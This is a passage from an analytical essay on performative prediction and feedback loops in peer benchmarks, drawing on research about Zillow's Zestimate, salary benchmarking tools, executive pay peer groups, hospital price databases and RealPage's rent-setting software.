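Stability means even less when A is zero, because companies then have no figure of their own to return to and every norm is stable. Companies that start with an average of 60 days will stay at 60, and would have stayed at 45 had they started there.

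### When retraining settles down

In papers on performative prediction, retraining "converges" when the model stops changing. "Settles" is a better word here, because a norm can stop changing without the organisations it is computed from becoming more alike.

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which repeated retraining settles on a single stable model from any starting point. They measure how far the data move when the model changes, using the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one pile of data into another. They multiply this sensitivity by a ratio, which is how fast the slope of the error measure can change divided by how sharply the measure curves around its minimum. The condition is met if the product is below one. With ordinary squared error the ratio is one, so a sensitivity below one is enough. For example, with a sensitivity of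 0.5, two norms that start 8 days apart are at most 4 days apart after one round, then 2, then 1.

Without the condition, retraining may never settle. For example, a model might forecast the chance that a road will jam. If the forecast is 50% or more, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear, but if it is lower, they all take the road and it jams. A developer who retrains on data from a clear day forecasts no jam, which causes one, then forecasts a certain jam, which prevents it, and so on forever. This example uses the same arithmetic as an abstract counterexample given by Perdomo and colleagues.

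Threshold rules like the drivers' are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that behaviour jumps whenever decision-makers act on a prediction that crosses a cut-off, and that these jumps make it harder to prove that retraining settles. Employers use cut-offs too, such as raising any salary that is more than 10% below the median. The jumps largely average out across a big pool if every employer picks its own cut-off, but if a bank or a consultant gives them all the same one, many may raise salaries in the same quarter.

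Limited data weaken the guarantee even when the response is smooth. Perdomo and colleagues show that with a large enough sample each round, retraining brings the model close to the stable one and keeps it close. Their proof for this case allows only half as much influence as before, and the model still keeps moving within that range. The wandering average of a five-company peer group is an extreme case of the same problem.

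Their theory also assumes that people react to each model afresh. But organisations have habits, and a company that moves a quarter of the way toward a norm is still three-quarters of its old distance from it. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, account for this by letting each round's data depend on the previous round's data as well as on the new model.

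Memory makes it harder for the loop to settle. In one of the paper's examples, the next outcome is 1 plus a fraction of the last outcome plus the same fraction of the prediction. The retrained prediction equals the last outcome, which therefore counts twice. With a fraction of 0.4 the outcome settles at 5, and with 0.6 it grows forever. The original condition would have allowed any fraction below one, but with memory the fraction must be below one-half. The averaging model also counts the last outcome twice. A company's own habit and the norm together give last quarter's average a weight of 1 − A, so only the pull toward what suits each company brings the average back after a disturbance.

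### What the 2026 papers add

The early theorems apply when predictions have a weak and smooth influence. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call these restrictions "patently false in practice". Several 2026 papers cover cases where they don't hold.

According to Farina and Perdomo, Anagnostides and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that strong influence makes a stable model hard to find by any method, not just by retraining. Once the influence is clearly above the threshold, finding a single stable model is at least as hard as a family of problems with no known efficient solution method.

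Farina and Perdomo avoid the obstacle by letting the developer choose at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data it produces. For the road that jams, a developer could forecast 50% on half the days and 49% on the others. The road would then jam on half the days. The average squared error would be about 0.255, and no fixed forecast could get below 0.25 on the same record.

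A developer can provably always find a stable mixture of models, however people respond, provided that the error measure is convex, or bowl-shaped. The method for finding it needs few deployments, because each tenfold gain in precision adds only a roughly fixed number. In earlier methods, the number of deployments grew as a power of the precision required. The difference would matter to a vendor that publishes a new norm only four times a year. However, a stable mixture guarantees only that the vendor has no reason to replace its models, not that organisations will stay different.

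Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that each outcome has a part that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and a part equal to β times the prediction. If β is between −1 and 1, retraining settles by itself. If β is larger, a penalty on large predictions can still make it settle. In his example, a click depends 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, yet repeated retraining eventually ranks items by quality.

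In the averaging model, β is L/(L + A), the fraction of a day that each extra day in the norm adds to clients' average if they have time to adjust fully between updates. This fraction is below one as long as A is above zero, so the norm returns to what suits the clients on average, provided that the vendor computes it without a constant error. The return may take a long time. With β at 0.9, each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so a vendor that updates quarterly needs about five and a half years to close 90% of the original gap.

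Hardt's result is less reassuring for a pay benchmark than for a ranking of videos, because employers need to know the level of pay. When the influence is strong enough to need the penalty, retraining preserves the order of the items but not their level. If β also varies from item to item, even the order can change. One occupation could end up above another only because its employers rely more heavily on the benchmark.

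The paper offers a way for a vendor to measure its influence. When nothing else changes, β is the ratio of one change in the norm to the change before it. Suppose the norm goes from $40,000 to $42,000 and then to $43,000. The second change is half the first, so β is 0.5 and the norm will settle at $44,000. In practice, inflation and hiring booms also move the salary norm, and Hardt shows that the ratio no longer isolates β when outside conditions change over time. A vendor could get around this by withholding an update from a random group of clients.

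### A measured loop in house prices

Researchers have measured both halves of the loop for house-price estimates, which is rare. The property website Zillow publishes an automatic valuation of American homes, the Zestimate, and uses the prices at which homes then sell to update its estimates. The Zestimate is not a peer benchmark and its users are mostly households, but the data follow the same path, from the estimate to its users and back.

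*Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) uses Zillow's updates to its algorithm to estimate how much sellers and buyers rely on the Zestimate, Zillow's estimate of a home's value. On average, a Zestimate that was $10,000 higher raised the expected sale price by $1,500, a reliance of 15%. In turn, when a home sold for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes rose by $2,000 or more.

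At 15% reliance, feedback adds little to the effect of a constant error. Under Hardt's formula, if the site retrained fully on the new prices, a permanent $10,000 overestimate would raise sale prices by $1,500 in the first round and by about $1,765 eventually. At 90% reliance, the same error would raise them by $9,000 at first and $90,000 eventually.

Malik and Manzoor argue that reliance on Zillow's home price estimates can reinforce itself. Zillow measures the accuracy of its estimates by comparing them with later sale prices. If people rely on the estimates, sale prices move closer to them, and the algorithm looks more accurate than it is. Zillow then displays a narrower range around each estimate, which persuades people to rely on the estimates more. In Malik and Manzoor's model, this can continue until buyers and sellers follow the estimates completely and prices no longer reflect what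 people want from a home.

That outcome depends on buyers and sellers taking the displayed range at face value and on the platform never correcting it. If people allow for the feedback, the effect weakens but does not disappear. The evidence for overconfidence is only suggestive. When Zillow overhauled its algorithm in June 2021, the average error fell from 4.36% to 3.41%, but the displayed range widened from 22.69% to 24.66%. The widening is consistent with the old range having been too narrow, but Malik and Manzoor say it does not confirm their model.

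Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, also studied the Zestimate but reached a less worrying conclusion. They found that listings and sales respond to the estimate, and that Zillow quickly updates the estimates for a home and its neighbours after a listing or sale. But the market disturbances they simulated were short-lived. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because a mistake about a single home also gradually fades in Malik and Manzoor's model. Malik and Manzoor are worried about a slow rise in everyone's reliance on the estimate.

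Peer benchmarks could produce a similar rise. As clients converge, the percentiles the tool displays move closer together. A manager who sees that the middle half of employers pay within $2,000 of one another has more reason to think there is a correct salary than one who sees a range of $8,000. L would then grow as dispersion fell. This is a conjecture, but a vendor could test it by showing the range to some clients and only the median to others.

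### What firms lose when they stop differing

The averaging model tracks one number and cannot show whether variety has any value. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) addresses that question with a simulation of 100 firms, each making 48 yes-or-no decisions. The value of each decision depends on some of the firm's other decisions, just as opening late may be profitable only for a shop with enough staff. A firm's performance is the average value of its 48 decisions. The simulation runs for 400 rounds, at five levels of interdependence between decisions.

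In each round, a firm looks for a single decision it could change to improve its performance. If no such change exists, the firm has reached what modellers call a local peak, though a very different combination of decisions might perform better. A firm can learn from others only after it reaches such a peak.

Under one arrangement, a stuck firm looks at ten other firms and copies part of what the best performer does, without checking whether it fits. Under another, it consults a shared catalogue. The simulation rebuilds this catalogue every round from up to ten of the best distinct combinations of decisions in the industry, listing sets of decisions that at least two of them share. The firm works out how up to ten entries would each perform in its own case and adopts the best. Like a client-derived norm, the catalogue is drawn from the firms that use it, but it lists many partial practices,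 whereas a benchmark usually gives one figure.

Almirall and Tucci measure diversity as the number of distinct combinations of decisions in use, divided by the number of firms. Over the second half of the simulation, diversity fell from 0.980 to 0.839 when firms copied the best visible peer, and from 0.975 to 0.915 when they chose locally from the catalogue. Firms that searched alone stayed almost completely distinct.

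Shared catalogues and individual role models also differ here in how much a firm copies and whether it checks the fit first. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences, so the gap between 0.140 and 0.060 does not show that shared catalogues are safer. At round 200 the two arrangements had no detectable difference, but by round 400 the catalogue had led to more diversity and a better best solution.

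Variety helped because it gave firms different practices to choose from. In the most diverse industries, letting firms compare ten catalogue entries instead of one raised the best performance any firm found by 0.0091. In the most uniform industries it added only 0.0004, because the entries were so alike. Making the firms as uniform as the design allowed lowered the best performance by 0.0268, about thirteen times the loss from filling the catalogue with practices from randomly chosen firms instead of top performers. These differences are small beside performance scores of around 0.7, and the units don't correspond to anything in a real industry, so the ranking of the effects matters more than their size.

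Imposing a common practice can make firms less alike overall. In a further experiment, Almirall and Tucci forced firms that were stuck to adopt the most widely supported practice, whether or not it suited them. The best performance fell by 0.0099, as expected, but the average pair of firms differed on 22.6 of the 48 decisions, compared with 18.1 when firms chose freely. The imposed practice fitted each firm badly in a different way, and each compensated by changing other decisions. Employers could likewise adopt the same salary and grow further apart in hours, training or workload, so a finding of convergence on one practice may not extend to the rest of the organisation.

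### What a disruption does to uniform and varied industries

Almirall and Tucci tested whether variety among firms limits the damage from a sudden change, which might hurt only some of them if they all work differently. At round 200 they redrew the values of the decisions, so the firms kept their practices but the practices had new consequences. The figures below give the best performance any firm had reached by the end.

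| | Least diverse (40% distinct) | Middle (79%) | Most diverse (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 0.7108 | 0.7278 | 0.7402 |
| A quarter of the decisions redrawn | 0.7136 | 0.7249 | 0.7340 |
| All decisions redrawn | 0.7160 | 0.7242 | 0.7317 |

The disruption helped the uniform industry and harmed the varied one. The uniform firms had run out of improvements. Each made only about 13 improving changes in the whole simulation without a disruption, and about 24 with a complete one. The varied firms were still gaining from a useful catalogue, and the disruption destroyed much of its value. A complete disruption went from helping an industry to harming it at the point where about 68% of firms were distinct.

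The uniform industry gains from a disruption because it was doing so badly beforehand. The most diverse industry still finished ahead in every row, and even after a complete disruption it did better than the uniform industry did without one. Losing variety therefore does harm mainly because the industry misses improvements, both before and after the shock.

The catalogue was also slow to reflect change. Immediately after a complete disruption, 93.4% of its practices were still common enough among the leading firms to stay listed. But the variation in how well they suited a given firm, which makes comparison worthwhile, had fallen to 58.1% of its earlier level. A peer benchmark built on what companies do has the same weakness. After a new law or a sudden rise in interest rates, it will keep showing the old practice until enough clients have abandoned it, and clients that follow the benchmark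 will be slow to do so.

The benefit to uniform industries is less robust than the advantage of diversity. When Almirall and Tucci strictly limited each firm to 20 changed decisions in each half of the simulation, complete disruption no longer clearly helped the uniform industry at two of the five levels of interdependence. Under this limit, the average uniform firm ended up 0.0082 worse off, even though the best solution improved by 0.0025 across all levels.

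The simulated firms also cannot go bankrupt, set prices or respond strategically to rivals, and no new firms enter. These omissions matter most in sectors such as insurance, where a firm may fail before it has time to search for something better. Almirall and Tucci use generative AI to motivate the simulation but do not test any AI system. An AI tool could act like the best visible peer if it gives every client the same answer, or like the catalogue if it offers options and leaves each client to judge them. Only data from real users can show which is more common.

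## What happens to pay when employers see a benchmark

Some of the best data from real users concern salaries. A payroll company with a salary benchmarking tool knows what each client pays, which jobs the client has looked up and roughly what median the client saw. Cullen and colleagues used all three in their study of one such tool, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026, to produce the first causal estimates of how salary benchmarking affects pay.

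### A product launch that worked like an experiment

When the company launched the tool, its account managers brought it up with clients during calls about payroll and other services. Few clients had asked for it, and the fee was negligible, so which firms got access, and when, depended largely on the order in which sales staff reached them. The economists compared 586 firms that gained access between December 2015 and January 2020 with 1,419 that never did. The company picked the comparison firms to resemble the others in size, state and industry, and the economists gave each one the start date of its closest match.

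The economists looked at people hired between January 2017 and March 2020, within five quarters of the firm's start date. New hires are easier to study than existing staff, because employers seldom cut anyone's pay but can offer a newcomer less than they had planned. For each hire, they calculated how far the starting salary was from the median for that job, as a percentage of the median.

The sample had 5,266 hires in jobs that a firm with access looked up, 39,686 in jobs that such firms did not look up, and 156,865 at firms without access. Comparing the jobs that firms looked up with those they did not helps rule out other explanations. If the firms that took the tool were also overhauling their pay policies, salaries in both groups of jobs should have moved toward the median. But a firm might use the benchmark for accountants to pay an accounting analyst, which would make this comparison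 understate the effect, whereas a comparison with firms without access avoids that problem.

### How far salaries moved

| New hires | Average gap from the median before access | After access |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs the firm looked up | 19.8% | 14.9% |
| Low-skill jobs the firm looked up | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| High-skill jobs the firm looked up | 24.0% | 20.5% |
| Jobs the firm did not look up | 20.8% | 22.0% |
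| Jobs at firms without access | 21.1% | 21.9% |

The gap between new hires' salaries and the median shrank by about a quarter in the jobs that firms looked up, and grew slightly in other jobs. After adjusting for these trends, Cullen and colleagues estimate that seeing the benchmark narrowed the gap by 5.0 percentage points when they compared jobs within the same firms, and by 6.2 when they compared firms with and without access. Firms that would have paid more than the median paid less, and firms that would have paid less than the median paid more. The share of new hires with salaries within 2.5% of the median rose from 11.6% to 22.1%.

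Salaries gathered mostly around the median, although the tool also displayed the 25th percentile, which employers wanting to pay less could have aimed for. Human resources textbooks recommend the median, and the tool put it at the top of the page and highlighted it in purple. Some users may have taken this prominence as advice from a company that knows a lot about pay. If so, the vendor's page design helped determine which salary its clients moved toward.

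Firms' responses varied. In a survey experiment, Cullen, Li and Perez-Truglia (2024) asked human resources managers what they would pay a future hire, then showed them an invented median salary. When the median was 15% above the planned salary, 27.9% of the managers raised their offer by the full 15%, and 44.2% raised it by less.

The gap shrank by 40% in low-skill jobs, such as bank teller and receptionist, but by only 14.6% in high-skill ones, such as software developer. Employers tend to treat candidates for low-skill jobs as interchangeable, so they can use one figure for all of them. For a software developer, the median is only a starting point, because candidates differ more and often negotiate. In an earlier draft, Cullen, Li and Perez-Truglia (2023) reported that 61.8% of the 68 experts they surveyed, most of them labour economists, had expected the opposite, a stronger effect in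 jobs that need more education.

Average pay hardly changed overall. The two comparisons gave estimates of −0.2% and +1.7%, neither distinguishable from zero. In low-skill jobs, however, convergence raised pay by 5.0% or 6.7%, depending on the comparison, because most employers had been paying less than the median. The share of low-skill hires still at the firm a year later also rose, from 41.1% to about 48%, though the increase was statistically significant at the 5% level in only one of the two comparisons.

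The study has some weak points. The company's records of searches begin in September 2019, so a job that a firm looked up only before then counts as one it never looked up. Such errors probably make the measured effect too small. On the other hand, firms chose which jobs to look up, and may have chosen those where they most needed the information. Hires in some jobs also came from only a few firms, such as the 539 bank tellers from 12 firms and the 208 hotel cleaners from two. The main result remained statistically significant when the economists allowed for similarities among hires at the same firm. But their measure mixes differences between firms with differences within them, so it does not show exactly how much more alike the firms' pay policies became.

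### Why employers paid different salaries in the first place

In standard models of the labour market, employers already know what others pay. If that were true, they would have learned nothing from a median and would not have changed their offers. Cullen and colleagues therefore built a model in which employers are unsure about the market.

In the model, all workers are identical, all jobs are equally pleasant, and there are more vacancies than workers. Each firm has one vacancy and knows how much revenue it would gain by filling it. All the firms make their offers at the same time, and the workers accept the highest ones. A firm that offers too much wastes money, and one that offers too little may hire nobody. A firm with many orders infers that other firms are probably busy too, so it expects strong competition and bids high, while a firm with few orders expects weak competition and bids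 low. Identical workers end up with different salaries because their employers made different guesses about the competition.

Suppose the lowest successful offer for a warehouse worker in some town is $36,000. A busy firm, for which the worker is worth $50,000, had planned to offer $41,000. A quieter firm, for which the worker is worth $38,000, had planned to offer $34,000 and would have hired nobody. If either firm alone finds out what the others are paying, its best offer is $36,000. The busy firm lowers its offer and the quieter firm raises its offer, as in the payroll data.

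The outcome is different if every firm knows the market. Suppose the firm that made the lowest successful offer would gain $40,000 from a worker. It can no longer hire for $36,000, because firms that value a worker almost as highly will outbid it. Competition raises everyone's salary to $40,000, and the quiet firm drops out. The economists prove that, averaged over strong and weak markets, salaries are higher when all firms see the benchmark than when none do. Without it, the firms that barely manage to hire tend to underestimate demand and bid too little, which makes hiring cheaper for the rest.

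This supports the view that pay benchmarks can increase competition, which matters for antitrust rules on sharing pay data. But the payroll study could not test that view, because it measured the effect of giving the information to one more firm, not to a whole market.

The model also doesn't fully match the data. It predicts that all pay differences for a job disappear once firms know the market, but about three-quarters of the average gap remained. Cullen and colleagues suggest several reasons. One job title can cover different kinds of worker, some employers have enough market power to pay less than others, and a firm may not want to pay a newcomer more than an existing colleague. The model doesn't explain why firms chose the median either. In the model, the best offer is the lowest one that will succeed, which could be above or below the median of past salaries. Many firms paid exactly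 the median, which suggests that some were following a rule of thumb or the tool's layout, and not just using new information to make a better bid.

### One drop, then no further change

The gap from the median fell in the first quarter after a firm gained access, then stayed at about the same level for the next four. If firms had kept closing 25% of the remaining gap each quarter, as in the averaging model, the gap could have shrunk to about 5% by the fifth quarter. In one comparison, the effect may have faded over time, but the estimates are imprecise and the other comparison does not show the same pattern. The study therefore found that firms moved towards a client-derived norm, but not that they kept moving closer to it.

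One reason may be that firms decide each offer afresh. Suppose a firm's budget and habits would lead it to offer a receptionist 20% less than the median, but after seeing the benchmark it offers 15% less. When it hires another receptionist, it has the same budget and habits and sees much the same benchmark, so it again offers 15% less. The first receptionist's salary might influence the second offer, but in 44.4% of cases the firm had nobody else in the job. Another possible reason is that the firms that follow the benchmark do so completely from the start, and the remaining gap comes from firms that ignore it and from differences between candidates.

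This kind of convergence also barely changes the median, because a salary that moves up or down to the median, but not past it, leaves the median where it was. The tool's benchmarks were stable, typically changing by 1.12% from one quarter to the next.

A firm can move the median only by pushing salaries past it, and few firms are big enough to move it much. Cullen and colleagues simulated what would happen if a firm raised the pay of all its new hires in a job by 10%. The next quarter's median for that job in the same state and industry would rise by only 0.23% on average, or 0.59% if the firm also gave existing staff the raise.

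Many firms acting together could have more influence, but in the last quarter of 2019, firms with access to the tool looked up only 20.8% of the positions they were hiring for. Suppose every client had the tool, looked up a fifth of its jobs and moved pay for each of those a quarter of the way to the benchmark. If the benchmark were a simple average, a one-dollar increase in it would then raise average pay by about five cents. This feedback would add only about a twentieth to any change in pay that began for another reason.

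Employers can also consult other sources. Cullen and colleagues compared the payroll company's median salaries with those on a popular free website for 86 frequently searched jobs, and most differed by more than 15%. Two firms that faithfully follow different benchmarks may therefore pay quite different salaries.

The 2023 draft tests more directly whether a benchmark can spread a pay change from one employer to another. The economists found cases in which a large employer raised its median pay for a job by at least 10%, which pushed up the benchmark. Five quarters later, pay had risen significantly more at firms that had looked up that benchmark than at firms that had not. The economists found no significant difference between the two groups for the most similar job in the same state and industry, where the benchmark had not jumped. The result is consistent with firms following the benchmark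 and not just reacting to a tighter labour market. But only nine firms had looked up an affected benchmark, and the test does not show whether their raises then pushed the benchmark up again.

Existing staff may be more exposed to a spiral, because each year's salary is the starting point for the next. Before firms had the tool, salaries fell in only 1% of yearly records. After firms gained access, annual raises in the jobs they looked up grew by an extra 0.9 or 1.4 percentage points, depending on the comparison. If underpaid staff get raises and overpaid staff keep what they have, average pay goes up, and so does any benchmark based on it. The economists warn against relying much on these estimates, because the records do not show whether a firm that looked up "bank teller" wanted to adjust the pay of all its tellers or only to answer one teller's outside offer.

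To detect a continuing loop, a study would have to vary access between whole labour markets. For example, a vendor could offer the tool to a tenth of employers in some cities and to most in others, then follow the median and spread of salaries in each city for five years or more. The study would also need records of rejected offers and withdrawn vacancies, which Cullen and colleagues did not have. Payroll data do not record a firm's decision not to hire after seeing the benchmark, although that decision removes a low offer from the market.

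### Chief executives and the peers their boards choose

Conditions favour a loop much more strongly in executive pay. Since 2006, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has required companies to disclose whether they benchmark executive pay and against whom. In fiscal year 2015, more than 95% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 named a peer group, according to a study by Larcker, McClure and Zhu cited by Cullen and colleagues. Nearly all the companies that supply the data therefore also use it, whereas most of the payroll company's clients never saw the medians that included their records. Chief executives also usually keep the job for several years, so one year's raise carries over into the next negotiation.

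Boards also choose the peer companies they compare pay with. Suppose a chief executive earns $9 million, and the four companies in the peer group pay $8 million, $10 million, $11 million and $12 million. The median is $10.5 million. If the board replaces the lowest-paying company with one that pays $14 million, the median becomes $11.5 million, although no company has changed what it pays. If the board then raises its chief executive's pay to match, the company becomes a higher-paying peer for other boards to choose.

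In *Inside the black box* (2010), Michael Faulkender and Jun Yang studied the new disclosures and found that boards tended to choose peers with highly paid chief executives, even after allowing for other company characteristics. The tendency was stronger where the chief executive also chaired the board. In *Are all CEOs above average?* (2011), John Bizjak, Michael Lemmon and Thanh Nguyen also found an upward bias in the choice of peers, particularly at companies outside the S&P 500. But they found that raises closed only about a third of the gap between a chief executive's pay and that of the peer group, so boards did not follow the benchmark mechanically.

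*Compensation Benchmarking, Leapfrogs, and the Surge in Executive Pay* (Thomas DiPrete, Gregory Eirich and Matthew Pittinsky, 2010) examines how such increases might spread. Each year a few chief executives get raises that move them well ahead of their peers. This raises the benchmark for other companies that include them in their peer groups, and those companies' boards then pay their own chief executives more. In simulations based on data from large American companies, this process could explain a considerable part of the growth in executive pay since the early 1990s. A few generous boards could therefore raise pay across the market even if most boards were only trying to keep up.

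A simulation can show that leapfrogging is a possible cause, but not that it was the actual one. Companies also grew over this period, and may have competed harder for the same executives. In a 2008 study, Bizjak, Lemmon and Lalitha Naveen concluded that benchmarking was mostly a practical way to find out what a company had to pay to keep its chief executive. Both accounts predict large raises for underpaid executives. Boards' choice of peers is better evidence of upward bias, because a board that only wanted to know the market rate would have no reason to favour companies that pay more.

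These studies mainly concern the level of executive pay, not its spread, and leapfrogging requires some companies to raise pay above their peers'. So they are better evidence that a peer benchmark can shift over time than that it makes companies more alike.

### Hospitals that saw what others paid

For hospital supplies, the adjustment was mostly a fall in high prices. Grennan and Swanson analysed purchase orders from more than 16% of American hospitals between 2009 and 2014. Hospitals joined the price database at different times, so the economists could compare those that already had access with those that didn't yet.

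Employers and hospitals are both buyers, but an employer that pays too little may lose staff, while a hospital that learns it has been paying less than others for stents has no reason to offer the supplier more. The database instead helps hospitals that pay too much, because they learn that the supplier has accepted less elsewhere. Information can therefore raise pay in low-skill jobs and lower the price of stents, even though buyers in both cases are moving toward what other buyers pay.

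One-sided adjustment should also lower the average price in the database. Hospitals that check the database later would then see a lower average, partly because earlier members had bargained harder. The average can fall only so far, because suppliers will not keep selling at a loss.

In the published version of their study, from 2020, Grennan and Swanson also found that sticky contracts limited savings. Hospitals could not respond to every update, because a hospital locked into a contract may have to wait until it can renegotiate. By contrast, an employer can use a benchmark the next time it fills a vacancy. The speed of a loop therefore depends on how often organisations can change their decisions, as well as on how often the vendor updates the norm.

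## Rent-setting software built on competitors' data

Landlords can act on new information even faster than employers, because they can change the asking rent for an empty flat every day. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued the company, alleging that competing landlords used the software to share confidential data and align their rents. RealPage settled without a trial and without admitting wrongdoing. The company has not published its full method for calculating rents, so much of the public account of it comes from the department's court filings.

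### From signed leases to a recommended rent

RealPage had three pricing products. YieldStar and the newer AI Revenue Management, which RealPage announced in 2020, drew on data from many landlords. Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in 2017, relied on figures that each landlord entered by hand.

The first two products collected records from the programs that landlords use to manage leases, rent payments and repairs. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) lists rental applications, newly signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and forecasts of occupancy. Landlords supplied such data daily, according to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Pinnacle, a large apartment manager. Advertised rents are public, but the confidential records also showed what a rival's tenants had agreed to pay and how many flats the rival expected to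 fill.

RealPage used these records to train its models, finding general patterns across many buildings. AI Revenue Management has three models. One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat in a particular building. The other two predict how likely a current tenant is to renew, one before the landlord approves a renewal offer and one afterwards, when the new rent is known.

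When it runs, the software applies those patterns to one building on one day. It estimates supply and demand for each floor plan, such as all the one-bedroom flats of similar size, and recommends a rent. According to the department, the software used rivals' confidential data at this stage too. It compared each floor plan with the lowest and highest rents for similar flats in other buildings, and RealPage and landlords gathered some of these rents by phoning or emailing competitors. For a building with less than two years of records, the software could use another building's.

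Suppose a landlord signs ten leases at a discount this morning. If RealPage's software uses the leases only for training, they slightly change a general estimate the next time the company retrains the model. If the software also uses them while running, they can change the rent it recommends tomorrow for the building across the street.

### The rules around the recommendation

Property managers can accept or review the rents the software recommends. Landlords could also set it to accept recommendations automatically within set limits. RealPage says that landlords may follow, change or ignore a recommendation, and that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than competitors' rents. Managers reportedly accepted 80% to 90% of recommendations.

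Some rules, which RealPage called guardrails, could override the models. The department alleged that the software derived a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling" from competitors' data. Recommendations could rise above the ceiling but could not fall below the floor.

Suppose similar flats nearby rent for $1,800 to $2,200. A landlord with many empty flats might do best at $1,700, but the software would recommend at least $1,800. A landlord with a waiting list could get a recommendation of $2,300. If both landlords accepted and the software recalculated the range from their rents, the top would rise to $2,300 and the bottom would stay at $1,800. In the averaging model, the norm drifted upward because every company aimed a little above it. A rule that restricts low recommendations more than high ones could have the same effect even if no landlord wanted to charge more than its rivals.

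Another guardrail raised the recommended rent once a floor plan reached its target occupancy. If a landlord needs to let five flats this month and the software lowers the target to four, the recommended rent rises after the fourth lease instead of the fifth.

RealPage's software combined competitors' data with the landlord's own to recommend a rent, and made accepting it the easiest option, whereas an employer who looks up a median salary still has to decide what to pay. A manager who saw a recommended rent of $1,950 could not easily tell how much of it came from the building's own vacancies and how much from rivals' leases.

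The department also alleged that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies and confidential market trends at RealPage's user meetings. If so, some of the alignment may have come from conversations that landlords could have had without an algorithm.

### Sharing information and coordinating rents

Landlords can share information without coordinating their rents. A landlord who learns from rivals' leases that demand is falling can cut rents sooner, which benefits tenants. But landlords can also use the same data to coordinate, which means choosing rents that maximise their combined profit.

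Suppose a landlord lets 100 flats at $1,500 a month each. If raising the rent to $1,530 made two tenants leave, monthly income would fall from $150,000 to $149,940, so a landlord acting alone would not raise it. But if one of those tenants moved into a competitor's empty flat, also at $1,500, the two landlords together would be $1,440 a month better off. Software would therefore recommend the increase if it maximised their combined income, but not if it maximised each landlord's own.

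Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* that RealPage almost certainly used its clients' data to forecast demand, but that outsiders do not know whether its software measured how tenants respond to one landlord's rent or to the rents of all its clients together.

The department's lawsuit alleged that landlords unlawfully agreed to share confidential data, and separately that they agreed to use software designed to align their pricing. It also alleged that RealPage had monopolised the market for such software, because rival vendors could not compete without a similar pool of data.

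### What happened to rents

Calder-Wang and Kim tried to separate the two effects using rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. By the end of that period, their data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million flats in 50 metropolitan areas. They relied on conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used pricing software and when they adopted it. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings and a third of the flats had the software, and the 20 largest management companies all used it.

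Software that only helps landlords respond to the market should leave a different pattern from software that coordinates them.

| | Responsive pricing in a downturn | Responsive pricing in a boom | Coordinated pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users compared with non-users | Lower rents, fuller buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Equal or higher rents, emptier buildings |
| Users as more of their neighbours adopt | Rents and occupancy both fall | Rents and occupancy both rise | Rents rise, occupancy falls |

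The economists first compared users of the software with non-users whose buildings were of similar quality and in the same metropolitan area. From 2008 to 2010, during the recession, users charged lower rents and filled more of their flats. From 2014 to 2016, during the recovery, they charged higher rents and filled fewer. Coordination cannot explain the lower rents, so the comparison is strong evidence that the software made rents follow the market more closely, both up and down.

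They then compared neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats. Responsive pricing alone would not produce this pattern, but high local costs could if landlords in expensive neighbourhoods were also more likely to buy the software. The number of nearby buildings using the other main program had no statistically significant effect. That is some evidence against the cost explanation, because high costs should push up rents whichever program the neighbours use.

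The final step was a test of conduct, which compares how well different theories of landlords' behaviour fit the rents they charged. A rent consists of a cost and a markup. Once economists have estimated how renters respond to rents, they can calculate the markup each theory implies and subtract it from the rent to get an implied cost. They then compare the implied costs with something that affects markups but should not affect costs, such as the number of similar buildings nearby. If a theory is right, its implied costs should be unrelated to that factor.

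Using data from ten cities, Calder-Wang and Kim compared a theory in which each landlord maximises its own profit with one in which users of the same program maximise their joint profit. They found that the joint-profit theory fit better for both YieldStar and LRO before RealPage bought LRO. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs. They also found no significant evidence that users of the two programs acted as one group after the purchase, which is consistent with other signs that RealPage kept the programs separate.

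Pooled data does not easily explain the LRO result, because LRO did not collect rivals' records automatically, although some landlords did enter confidential information about competitors. If its users coordinated, shared rules or contact between landlords may have mattered more than a shared database. The test may also have picked up something else that users of the same program have in common. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to either algorithm and do not claim to explain how coordination came about.

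Capacity is another possible explanation. A landlord may learn from the software that a building earns more when it is 94% full than when it is 97% full, and raise rents without considering its rivals. This would explain higher rents and emptier buildings among users during a boom, but would less easily explain a pattern that strengthens as neighbours adopt the same program. The test also allows the cost of letting one more flat to rise as a building fills up. If that relationship is modelled wrongly, however, a capacity constraint could look like coordination.

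The test has other limits. It picks the better of two theories, but both may be wrong. The rent data are yearly and record asking rents, not what tenants paid. They also assign each building's 2019 manager to all earlier years, so some buildings count as users before they had the software, although the economists argue that such mistakes make coordination harder to detect. The data end before the release of AI Revenue Management, the newest product in the lawsuit.

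### How much higher

In 2019, the average markup was $25 a month higher under joint profit maximisation than under competition, a difference of a little under 2% of the average rent in the ten cities. The difference is small partly because most renters who leave a building over its rent go somewhere outside the sample, so the other landlords in the sample gain little from them.

Calder-Wang and Kim apply the $25 a month to about 4.2 million flats nationwide, of which roughly 1.5 million used LRO. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month on 4.2 million flats comes to $1.26 billion. In slides presented at a Federal Trade Commission conference six days after the date on the paper, they put the figure at $53 a month for the same number of flats. The White House Council of Economic Advisers had put the cost at $70 a month in 2024.

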